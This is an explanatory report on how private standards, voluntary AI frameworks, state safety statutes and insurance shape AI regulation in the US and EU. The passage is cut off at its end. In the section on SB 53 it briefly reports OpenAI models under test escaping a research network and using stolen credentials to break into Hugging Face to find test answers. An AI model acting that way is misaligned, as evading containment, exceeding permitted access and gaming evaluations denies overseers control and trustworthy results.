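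In 2013 three of these bodies, including ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal documents online. They won in the district court in 2017, but the D.C. Circuit sent the case back a year later. The district judge then examined 217 standards one by one and in 2022 allowed the nonprofit to post 184 of them in full. She ruled against it on 32 standards whose posted text differed from the edition that the law cited. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in September 2023. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* explains that the court held non-commercial publication of incorporated standards to be fair use, an exception to copyright. The standards bodies had not shown substantial harm to their sales, although the nonprofit had been posting standards for years.

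On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, took a similar view of UpCodes, a commercial publisher that had posted ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence. LawNext (2026) reported that all ten are part of the International Building Code, a private model code. Philadelphia and many other places made the standards law by adopting this code, which cites them. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), but UpCodes still displays the versions that the 2018 code cites. Anyone who wants to know the law under that code needs those older versions.

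In refusing a preliminary injunction, the Third Circuit found only that UpCodes would probably win. Copyright owners object to the court's reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges gave too much weight to UpCodes's stated mission of helping the public follow the law.

Neither appeals court required anyone to publish a standard for free. The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would let standards bodies keep their copyright in incorporated standards if people can read them online. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but it fell just short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required.

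### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union has relied on private standards for product safety since 1985. Its legislators write general "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this method to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The companies that put these systems on the market must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

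Article 40 of the Act gives providers a reason to use harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a system follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's 2025 standardisation request lists the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 as eligible for this "presumption of conformity".

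A provider can ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the Act. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system either way, so ignoring the standard mainly means more work and less certainty. But for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, it must use an outside assessor. Elected legislators set this requirement without seeing the standards first. The reference is at least static, because the Commission cites a dated edition, and a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too.

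Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint the experts who write the drafts in working groups. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

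The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven officials in JTC 21 who could take part in meetings but could not vote or draft. It said it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with how detailed their technical requirements were. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one that it has cited.

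The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a quality management system, and ruled the standard unsuitable. The two texts define "risk" differently, and their management systems have different aims. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft accepts from suppliers, therefore gives no presumption of conformity under European law.

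In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge describe a dilemma for the EU. It wants private experts to write the detailed rules, but the rules are too political for it to give up control. They found that the Commission had intervened in the AI work to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights, and they warn that this could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The intervention also gives more control to Commission officials than to elected members of the Parliament.

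### How private standards became part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so it could interpret them even though a private body had written them. The builder had sued its supplier after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre because the crushed rock under the building contained pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The Irish courts needed to know what a European standard for such rock required. The Court did not make the standard compulsory, and it held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts in a dispute over a contract of sale.

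A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 5 March 2024 strengthened the argument that everyone should be able to read the standards that laws incorporate. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the European Commission for four standards on toys and on nickel in products. The Commission refused, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice reversed that judgment, holding that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the Commission's reasons for secrecy.

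The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them. But the judgment did not abolish copyright in them, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the first standard for the AI Act, is still on sale as a PDF. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

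### Who sits in the committee

It is hard to find out who writes the AI standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21 for *Bias baked in* (2025). Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%, and that almost a quarter of these came from US companies. According to the group's questions to the European Commission (2025), 16% were academics and 9% represented civil society.

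The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire with nearly the opposite result, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Consultants may explain part of the difference, because the campaign group counted them with industry and some may have described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't check either figure. The committee's platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. When participants use information from meetings, the committee's code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

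Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Consumer representatives sit in every working group. But the EU gives the consumer organisation only about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for all their standards work, including AI. A large technology company can easily spend more than that on its own experts.

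Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would make affiliations and minutes public and require consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission replied that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest but a weak one for keeping them secret. The Commission also argued that releasing drafts and related documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

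Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more openness, but her suggestions are not binding.

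### Late standards and postponed duties

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one, in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*. In October 2025 they agreed to exceptional measures to speed up the work. The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that these measures let small groups of experts already active in the committee finish the most delayed drafts.

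The other main change let a standard skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The public could comment on the text, but not in time to change the first version that had legal effects. The standards bodies reduced public participation to save time, much as GSA did with its first two-week comment period.

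Even so, the standards weren't ready when the main high-risk duties were due to start. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these duties start only once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The date of a legal duty would then have depended partly on how fast a private committee worked. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and gave late standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons for the delay. The law, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have applied.

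| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The committee had no power to change these dates, and elected representatives voted for the delay. But the committee's slow work helped postpone protections that the same institutions had passed two years earlier. Companies with experts on the committee could benefit from the delay, although there is no good evidence that any of them slowed the work on purpose. The technical difficulty of the task and an unrealistic deadline are enough to explain the slow pace.

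CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It covers how a provider organises its work, not how accurate a system must be or how people should oversee it. Other standards are not yet ready. The one on cybersecurity was due in August 2025 but reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027.

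### When providers define adequacy themselves

The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, finds that it agrees with human recruiters 90% of the time, and writes in its technical file that this is appropriate. A regulator might care more about how often the software wrongly rejects applicants over 50, but without a standard, the regulator has no published threshold or test to show that the company chose the wrong measure.

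Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that providers who fill such gaps in effect set the standard. When a case reaches a regulator or a court, the provider's own documents may be the only detailed account of what compliance means. The essay compares this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm with no outside benchmark for an acceptable error rate and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. A benchmark might have exposed the problem earlier, but the scandal also involved harsh rules and officials who ignored complaints, which a technical standard would not have fixed.

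The argument is stronger for the future than for the present. Providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to certify them under the Act, so the postponement gives the committee time to publish standards before providers' own definitions have much legal weight. But if a standard is still missing in December 2027, providers will have to certify their systems anyway. Smuha (2025) argues more broadly in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress. A complete set of standards would limit providers' freedom to define adequacy, but they would still assess themselves for most of the listed uses.

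When standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can instead write "common specifications" under Article 41, which give the same presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and preferred to issue guidance. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to use common specifications for politically contested matters, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Commission officials would then write the rules under a public mandate, though they would need technical expertise found mostly in industry.

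### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the EU has so far used a voluntary code instead of a harmonised standard. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

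The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts, and model developers also had separate workshops with the lead drafters. The process was more open than JTC 21's because everyone knew who was leading the work and could read the drafts for free. The Parliament had voted for having a code and for the duties behind it, but it did not vote on the code's text.

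By early August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but it must still meet the Act's duties. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In 2025 the Commission warned companies that hadn't signed to expect more requests for information. It also suggested that they compare their own measures with the code's, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,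 and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of its commitments under the code.

The code is still weaker than a harmonised standard. The Commission presents the two as comparable, but the European Parliamentary Research Service points out that only a standard gives a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows every measure could therefore still have to prove that it obeyed the Act.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of Commitment 8 of the code, under which developers agree to decide who is responsible for managing serious risks. It interprets the commitment as lawyers would a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text, and it ends with a detailed checklist for developers. Developers that have signed the code will find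 it hard to treat the checklist as optional. Non-signatories will probably read it before explaining to the Commission why their own arrangements are just as good.

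## Courts and statutes that hold developers to voluntary frameworks and their own policies

A voluntary standard can cost a company money in court even if no statute mentions it. When an injured person sues, a judge or jury can use a published framework to help decide how careful the company should have been.

Many of these claims are for negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the harm as a result. The standard of care is roughly the level of precaution a reasonable company would have taken in the same situation. Legislatures seldom define it. Judges have developed the rules case by case, and juries usually decide whether a defendant met the standard.

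### Custom and guidance as evidence

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed storm warnings that would have sent them into port. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable in 1932. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting them. Courts still treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows it can be found negligent.

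A company that ignored published guidance can also win in court. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* cites *Elledge*, a South Carolina case about a girl who broke her leg on school playground equipment. The trial judge had kept federal safety guidelines from the jury because the school district had never adopted them. An appeals court ordered a new trial with the guidelines admitted, but only as evidence. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida likewise called advisory guidelines admissible but "not conclusive".

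In most states, according to Fryc, a company accused of selling a defective product can also point to industry standards. Following them can help it avoid punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. However, courts have made exceptions when a manufacturer met the standard but resisted a safer design because of its cost.

### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed his reasoning as a formula. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

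Suppose a company sells care homes an AI tool that turns doctors' notes into medicine doses. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious error, which would cause $20 million of harm, so the expected loss is $400,000 a year. For $200,000 a year, a pharmacist could check all unusually high doses and cut the chance to 0.5%. This would reduce the expected loss by $300,000, so a company that skips the check is negligent. Checking the remaining doses would cost another $500,000 and cut the chance to 0.1%. This would save only a further $80,000, so the company can reasonably decline.

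A company that checks only high doses can use these numbers to defend itself even if an industry guideline recommends checking every dose. A company is still negligent if it follows a guideline that recommends no checks. A jury may take a guideline as evidence that the danger was well known or that a check was practical, but the jury still has to weigh the cost against the risk.

The result depends heavily on a probability that may be little more than a guess. If the chance of an error without checks were 1% instead of 2%, the first check would save only $100,000 a year, and skipping it would not be negligent. Experts can easily disagree by more than that about a new AI system. The NIST AI RMF doesn't settle such disagreements, because it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

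### Have courts relied on an AI framework?

Fryc claims that judges already rely on the NIST AI RMF and similar documents when they decide how careful a company should have been. But the decisions Fryc cites are about matters such as playgrounds and cruise ships. Fryc mentions one lawsuit over an AI chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only to show that plaintiffs are using product liability law.

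Nair (2026) goes further in *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary*, claiming that plaintiffs' lawyers treat NIST's standards for AI agents as binding. The article, which appears to be machine-written, names no AI case and concedes that NIST is still developing the standards. It relies on *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case about stolen employee data. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that an employer has a duty to protect such data, but there had not yet been a trial about which precautions were adequate. Nair also expects the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to enforce consensus standards, but President Trump ordered the task force created to challenge state AI laws.

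As of early December 2026, no court appears to have used the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 in a reported decision to judge whether a company had been careful enough. The frameworks may still influence disputes, most of which settle, and a company that expects a plaintiff's lawyer to cite a framework may adopt it as a precaution. But a company that ignores the NIST framework usually loses nothing in court until someone is hurt, and even then the framework is only one piece of evidence against it.

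### Statutes that reward following a framework

Legislatures can give a framework a more definite effect through a safe harbour, which protects a party from some liability if it followed a named standard. Some safe harbours are affirmative defences, which defeat a claim even if the accusation is true, but the defendant has to prove that it qualifies. Others are rebuttable presumptions, which means that once a company shows it followed the framework, the court assumes it took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise.

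Ohio's 2018 safe-harbour law gives businesses an affirmative defence against claims that unreasonable security led to a data breach, if their written security programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law sets no minimum standard for businesses that don't want the defence. Connecticut's 2021 law protects businesses only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.

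Texas applied the idea to AI in 2025, in a law that bans a few practices, such as intentionally designing a system to encourage suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. If it finds the violation through its own adversarial testing, it doesn't need to follow a framework. The defence is therefore not open to everyone who follows the NIST AI RMF, though it is often summarised that way. Only the state attorney general can sue under this law, and the defence does not cover an injured person's ordinary negligence claim.

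Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use high-risk AI to run a risk management programme based on the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. It would also have made following such a framework part of an affirmative defence. The legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments.

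Companies will still have to notify consumers when using automated systems for important decisions, explain adverse outcomes, and let consumers correct wrong data and ask for human review in some cases (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that companies must keep records and that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. But following the NIST or ISO framework is no longer a defence, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

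| Law | Effect of the framework | What happens when the framework changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 (cybersecurity) | Defence against claims over a data breach | Businesses have a year to adapt |
| Connecticut, 2021 (cybersecurity) | No punitive damages | Businesses have six months to adapt |
| Texas, 2025 (AI) | Part of a defence against the attorney general | The newest version counts |
| Colorado, 2024 (AI, never in force) | Required, and part of a defence | The newest version would have counted |
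| Colorado, 2026 (AI, from January 2027) | None | Nothing |

Most of these laws use dynamic references, so NIST or ISO can change the conditions of a defence without another legislative vote. This is less worrying than a dynamic reference in a mandatory rule, because a company that doesn't follow the new version loses only the extra protection. Accident victims may lose more, because if a company can qualify for the defence by having good procedures, a victim may go without compensation even when a particular precaution was plainly inadequate. A New York bill that Fryc describes would at least let the state's elected attorney general choose which other standards qualify.

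### Laws that make a company follow its own policy

California, New York and Illinois have made developers' voluntary safety policies for their most capable models enforceable. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the California Legislature noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such policies but that not all of them reported enough. The bill's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

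A promise becomes enforceable under SB 53 in four steps.

1. The company writes a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
2. It publishes the framework on its website.
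3. The statute requires it to comply with what it wrote.
4. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Before SB 53, a company that broke a safety promise mainly risked damage to its reputation or an accusation that it had deceived its customers. The law makes breaking the promise unlawful in itself, even if nobody was hurt or misled.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's governor signed amendments to its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

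| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

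Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties. Legislators also cut the maximums. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

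Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish the report with redactions. The audit can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but a company that follows a lax framework could pass.

### The incentive to promise less

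Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for 30 days before release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. The first then tests a model for 20 days and the second for five. The first can be fined for breaking its framework, even though it tested for four times as long, while the second can probably argue that five days was appropriate.

Courts in negligence cases have tried to avoid making companies' voluntary rules binding. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle relied on the store's own manual for dealing with spills. The Indiana Supreme Court held that a company's internal rules can be evidence but don't set the legal standard, because companies should be able to follow best practices without turning them into legal duties. SB 53, by contrast, legally requires companies to follow their own rules.

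Whether a developer has broken its own framework can depend on the framework's wording, and the developer can benefit if that wording is unclear. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when the cyber risk came with long-range autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

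Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that to comply with SB 53 you have to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The incentive to promise less has some limits. A company has to address all ten topics, including the difficult ones, and journalists and competitors can see when it weakens a promise. The New York Legislature also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, which makes a vague description riskier.

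### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has separate sections for industry-wide recommendations and the company's own safety roadmap, and it provides for Risk Reports and external review.

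Anthropic made this change less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, perhaps because it no longer wanted to make a promise that a state could enforce. The company gave other reasons. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These explanations are self-interested but plausible, because a long pause would cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine.

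It isn't clear that SB 53 covered the promise. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law, and it continued to call its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary". The attorney general could argue that both documents meet the statute's broad definition of a framework, but no court appears to have decided this. If only the compliance framework counts, a developer can put its legal duties in one document and its more ambitious promises in another, and break those promises without being fined for violating its framework.

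thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises are worthless. But SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the promise even if the law had covered it. A developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy by 26 May.

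### What the legislators did not vote on

Elected representatives authorised these laws. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final vote of 29 to 8 in the California Senate. The Daily Herald reports that five senators voted no in Illinois and the House vote was unanimous. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

The legislators voted on which companies to cover, which topics a framework must address, what companies must report and how large the penalties are. They left each company to decide how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, which safeguards are enough and when it must hold a model back. In effect, the laws contain a dynamic reference to a document that the regulated company writes. The public has no right to comment on that document, and the attorney general can penalise a company for breaking its framework but not for choosing low standards.

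There is a reasonable case for holding developers to safety rules they write themselves, but it is a case for delegating the decision, and a legislature could delegate it to a public agency that takes comments instead. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that SB 53 will produce evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had fixed a safety threshold in 2025 might well have chosen a bad one.

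All three laws also let federal guidance become binding. A developer can choose to follow a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" that a state agency has designated as equivalent, but it then breaks state law if it fails to meet that document's requirements. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it can replace the whole Act if the federal document also requires outside audits. Federal officials could issue guidance without notice and comment, and an Illinois agency could list it on a website and so make it enforceable against developers that opt in.

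Legislators did vote on which incidents companies must report, but the list has already proved too narrow. KQED reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from the company's research network and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of this triggered SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Assembly's analysis shows that lawmakers narrowed some of them to cases of actual harm while they were considering the bill.

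In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI can correct or weaken its own framework in an afternoon, whereas the legislature has to pass another bill in public to correct its definition of an incident.

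## Insurers that make safety standards a condition of cover

A company that might have to pay damages usually buys liability insurance, which covers legal costs and damages up to a fixed limit. An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for it, so it can demand precautions that no court or legislature has ordered.

### How a standard gets into a policy

An underwriter decides whether to insure a company and on what terms. The company first fills in a questionnaire, which might ask whether it follows the NIST AI RMF or tests its models against attacks. The underwriter may also send an auditor. If the answers are poor, the underwriter can refuse cover, raise the premium or lower the coverage limit.

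The insurer can also write a precaution into the policy as a warranty, the customer's promise that something is true and will stay true. For example, the customer might promise that an employee approves every payment an AI agent makes. Traditionally, an insurer could refuse a claim if the customer had broken a warranty, even if the breach was unrelated to the loss. Britain and many American states have softened this rule.

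Insurers often discover a broken promise only after an accident. International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers found that the company used it to protect its firewall but not its servers. Travelers sued to cancel the policy from the start, and the company agreed within two months. A company in this position loses its cover just when it needs it, and anyone it has harmed may lose the benefit of that cover too.

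### When a company can go without cover

Some laws make insurance compulsory. In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or another guarantee. Here legislators decide that a company must have cover, but insurers still choose most of the conditions.

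Private parties can make insurance just as necessary. Banks require borrowers to insure mortgaged buildings, and many businesses want proof of cover before they sign a contract. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of oil tankers, which nearly all major oil ports turn away if they lack liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

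No American law appears to require developers of general-purpose AI models to carry liability insurance, although the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for such a law. The largest developers can also manage without much insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. According to CSIS, both have explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. Insurers therefore have more power over a small firm that needs a policy to win customers than over the developers of the most capable models.

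### The AI exclusions of 2026

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer hasn't priced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

Insurers can now exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies with standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that is unrelated to the standards body ISO. Verisk issued three optional exclusions, effective January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", quotes the definition, which includes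 any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses".

An exclusion of this kind does not reward safety, because a company that checks every chatbot answer loses the same cover as one that checks nothing. Both may use less AI as a result, or they may carry on without insurance. The exclusion becomes a safety condition only if an insurer offers to remove it for customers that meet a standard.

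More than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. But an insurer can file an exclusion and never use it. AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a Verisk executive who did not know how many insurers were adopting the wording. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but said customers might resist.

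CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI use, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, sponsored the CSIS research. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims.

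Some exclusions are still very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover because an opponent mentioned AI in a lawsuit. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, and they differ in how closely they check their customers.

| Seller | How it checks the customer |
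|---|---|
| Munich Re | Evaluates the AI tool and agrees on a target for its performance |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Requires certification to its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Beazley | Asks structured questions about AI governance |
| Testudo | Promises no invasive, time-consuming audits |

### Who writes AIUC-1 and who profits

AIUC, a San Francisco startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. An outside auditor reviews the evidence every year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. These tests should reveal more about a product than an ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate. LRQA, which helps companies prepare for AIUC-1, says certification enabled the voice-AI company ElevenLabs to buy an insurance policy.

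AIUC worked on the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, according to the audit firm Schellman. Sensiba, another auditor, says more than 250 security leaders support it. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents and so have good reason to want strict tests. Members of the public whom an agent might harm have no comparable role.

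AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that this arrangement resembles the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The customer also picks its auditor and decides which of its AI agents to certify. Schellman and the British Standards Institution (BSI) are among the firms that sell AIUC-1 audits. BSI also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA, a policy research centre.

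AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused accidents. However, Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and sells policies on behalf of insurers such as Beazley. If so, much of the loss would fall on those insurers. AIUC could still lose their business, but it might earn fees for years before a serious claim revealed a weak test.

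### When a certificate is worth buying

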